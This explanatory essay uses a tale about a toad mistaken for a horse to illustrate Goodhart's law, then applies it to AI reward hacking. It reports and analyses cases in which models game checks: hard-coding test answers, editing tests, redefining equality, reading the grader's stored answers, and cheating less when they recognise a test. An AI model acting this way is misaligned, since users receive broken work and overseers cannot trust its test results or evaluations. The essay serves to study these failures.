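The economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, stated the law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had noticed fairly steady relationships between the amount of money in circulation and the rest of the economy, and they set targets for money growth in the hope of influencing the economy. In the 1970s these relationships broke down. Goodhart thought the oil shock and high inflation could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He remarked, as a throwaway joke, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control.

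*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites later evidence from a range of developed economies. In each country, the measure of money that the authorities targeted had a different relationship to the economy than the measures they did not target. This suggested that people responded to the targeting itself.

Many people now know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That version is broader than Goodhart's and leaves out his qualifier "tend to".

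### Which variant fits the toad

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. It describes a regulator who has a goal, G, but can see only a proxy, M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. In a Goodhart effect, optimising for the proxy destroys its statistical link with the goal. The paper does not discuss the toad, so fitting it to these categories is a matter of interpretation.

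Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the measure. In this model, M = G + noise, so a horse's score on the marks is its real quality plus some luck. The top scorers will tend to be both good and lucky. If luck and quality are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a horse that scores ten points above average will typically be only five points better than average. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give the example of picking basketball players by height alone. They say this variant seems the easiest to correct, because one can discount high scores in advance. The son's mistake is different, since he chose a toad, not a horse whose quality he had overestimated.

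*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation and shows that the law is weak when errors are normally distributed. But if huge errors are common enough compared with huge differences in quality, then at the top, higher scores go with lower quality. A toad that beat every horse on the marks would have an error of that size in its score.

Extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, is the closest match to the tale. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere. A rule that is correct near the ground therefore fails higher up. Similarly, Bo Le's marks predict quality only among horses, if at all.

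Even the extremal variant fits the tale imperfectly, because the son hardly optimised anything. In that variant, the search for ever higher scores leads the searcher beyond familiar cases. The son settled for two marks out of three and went astray out of ignorance. A more diligent son, who examined every animal in the state and chose the one with the highest forehead for its size, would fit the definition better, though he probably would not have brought home a horse either.

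The tale is not a case of causal Goodhart, because the son did not alter the toad. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who changes the grades raises the scores without teaching anyone anything, and a groom could similarly trim a horse's hooves to match the manual without making it a better horse.

The adversarial variant requires another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. This variant does not fit the tale, because the toad was not trying to pass for a horse. The merchant who paid Bo Le to glance back at his horse fits much better, because he bought a glance that bidders relied on as a sign. Emperor Cheng's court, which Mei Fu accused of choosing men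 by old methods, ran a similar risk, since ambitious men can learn what a court looks for and supply it.

### Toads and breeders in numbers

An invented example illustrates the difference between the son's mistake and Goodhart's law. Suppose a market has 1,000 horses, of which 10 are superb. The marks appear in 8 of the superb horses and in 99 of the other 990. A buyer who picks one of the 107 marked horses has a 7.5 per cent chance of getting a superb one. Picking any horse at random would give him a 1 per cent chance, so the marks are well worth using even though they are far from reliable.

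If 5,000 toads are added, all bearing the marks, there are 5,107 marked animals, of which only 8 are superb horses. The buyer's chance of picking one falls to 0.16 per cent, and he would do very slightly better by choosing at random from all 6,000 animals. The marks are as informative as before among the horses, but the unstated condition that the animal is a horse no longer holds. A buyer who ignores the toads again has a 7.5 per cent chance.

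Now suppose there are no toads and buyers pay extra for marked horses. In an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, breeders aim for the marks until 594 of the 990 ordinary horses have them, while the number of superb horses stays the same. Only 8 of the 602 marked horses are then superb, or 1.3 per cent, which is hardly better than chance.

Telling this buyer to consider only horses would not help, because every animal in the market is a horse. He could add more marks to his list, but they would help only until the breeders copied them too. He would do better to keep the list secret or to race the horses. The example also assumes that breeding for high foreheads does not affect speed. If it also made horses faster, the marks would still become a worse guide to which horse to buy, but the buyers would have better horses.

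### From a boat race to coding tests

AI systems can fail in both ways. When a system satisfies the letter of its objective without doing what its designers wanted, researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case, in which a system learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners through reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the system received rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly (DeepMind, 2020).

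Rewarding the boat for hitting blocks made sense only if hitting them also brought it nearer to the finish, and the system had no way to discover this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the research organisation METR, points out that the system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. In this respect it was like Bo Le's son. Unlike the son, it was pushed hard in training towards a higher score, so the boat is a proper case of Goodhart's law.

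For some years researchers could treat such cases as accidents. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton applied the four variants of Goodhart's law to language models. They did not expect to see the adversarial variant because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, but they said later systems might well be able to.

Programmers now give long tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise software largely by themselves. Most don't have time to read everything an agent writes, so they rely on automated tests. The tests describe the program much as the marks describe a horse.

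*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent can satisfy the tests for a program without building the program itself. Its 30 tasks ranged from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Each came with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them, without adding any requirements to the specification. The paper measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

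Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed 100 per cent of the visible tests and 35 per cent of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group results, but it could not group the results of a join, like a horse with a fine head and fine legs that cannot walk. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code.

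The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It scored 97 per cent on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53 per cent on the visible tests and 43 per cent on the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the lookup table had a higher visible score. Similarly, a buyer who ranked animals only by how many of the three marks they had would choose a toad with all three over a horse with two.

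Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose parts did not work together. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues warn that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. An honest programmer can also write code that works in simple cases and breaks in complicated ones. Much of what SpecBench measures may be closer to the son's mistake than to the breeders' trick.

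*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by making it impossible to pass honestly. It altered tests to contradict the written task. A task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test accepted only code that classed 7 as not prime. The instructions told the models to put the written task first, to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to modify the tests. A model could therefore pass only by violating the written task. On realistic software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark and 76 per cent in another. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that gave the wrong answer only for the case being tested, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

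### Knowing what the user wanted

Bo Le's son sincerely mistook the toad for a horse, but some AI models produce the wrong thing and, when asked, say that the user did not want it. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast piece of mathematical code. The model's program instead searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

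Asking o3 not to cheat did not come close to stopping it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for another task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs. The rate was also 80 per cent when o3 was told not to cheat, 70 per cent when it was told not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when it was asked to use methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences between them may be chance.

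An answer given afterwards is weak evidence of what guided a model's behaviour, though, because the model may not have considered the mismatch until somebody pointed it out. METR also found tasks on which o3 reliably judged its shortcuts acceptable. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied tests of hacking skill in which models were allowed to attack only some systems. When asked, the models called their own rule-breaking wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

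*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test than asking the model. A model that follows its developers' wishes behaves identically to one that follows the grader, the process that scores its work, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

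The experiments used versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model became much more sensitive to the grader as training went on. These results are not for the o3 that the public used, but they show that a model can have information about what its developers want and still act on what it has learned the grader rewards. Breeders do much the same when they know that buyers want speed but breed for foreheads because foreheads sell.

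### What a fuller description can fix

Bo Le's son lacked only a piece of information that one more line in the manual would have supplied. Some coding agents are in a similar position. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. But on the compiler task it rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to meet so many demands at once.

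Clearer instructions can sometimes reduce cheating, even in models that can recognise the user's intention. On short programming problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent by telling it to stop and report faulty tests. On the larger software repairs, stricter wording only reduced the rate from 66 to 54 per cent. If a system is pursuing the score, describing the intention more fully mostly repeats information it already has. Describing the scoring more fully gives it more to aim at.

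A written account of good character has a similar weakness. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes experiments on small models trained to follow such an account. After further training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the models cheated on new tasks too.

Changing what the system can gain, or what it can see, often works better. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a way to flag a faulty task and end the run, its cheating on the software repairs fell from 54 to 9 per cent, though the same option reduced cheating much less in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. METR recommends repairing a scoring system when a model exploits it, and warns against simply punishing the exploits that a monitor catches. Punishment also rewards the cheating that the monitor misses, as a buyer who rejects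 badly faked foreheads encourages sellers to make better fakes.

Cheating also makes tests of what models can do unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

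The newest models cheat much less in some tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios several times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. But a cheating rate is also a proxy, and a model that recognises a test can behave more honestly there than elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's hardly changed. The experiment was small and quick, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, Fable 5.2's low cheating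 rates in recognisable tests will be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary work.
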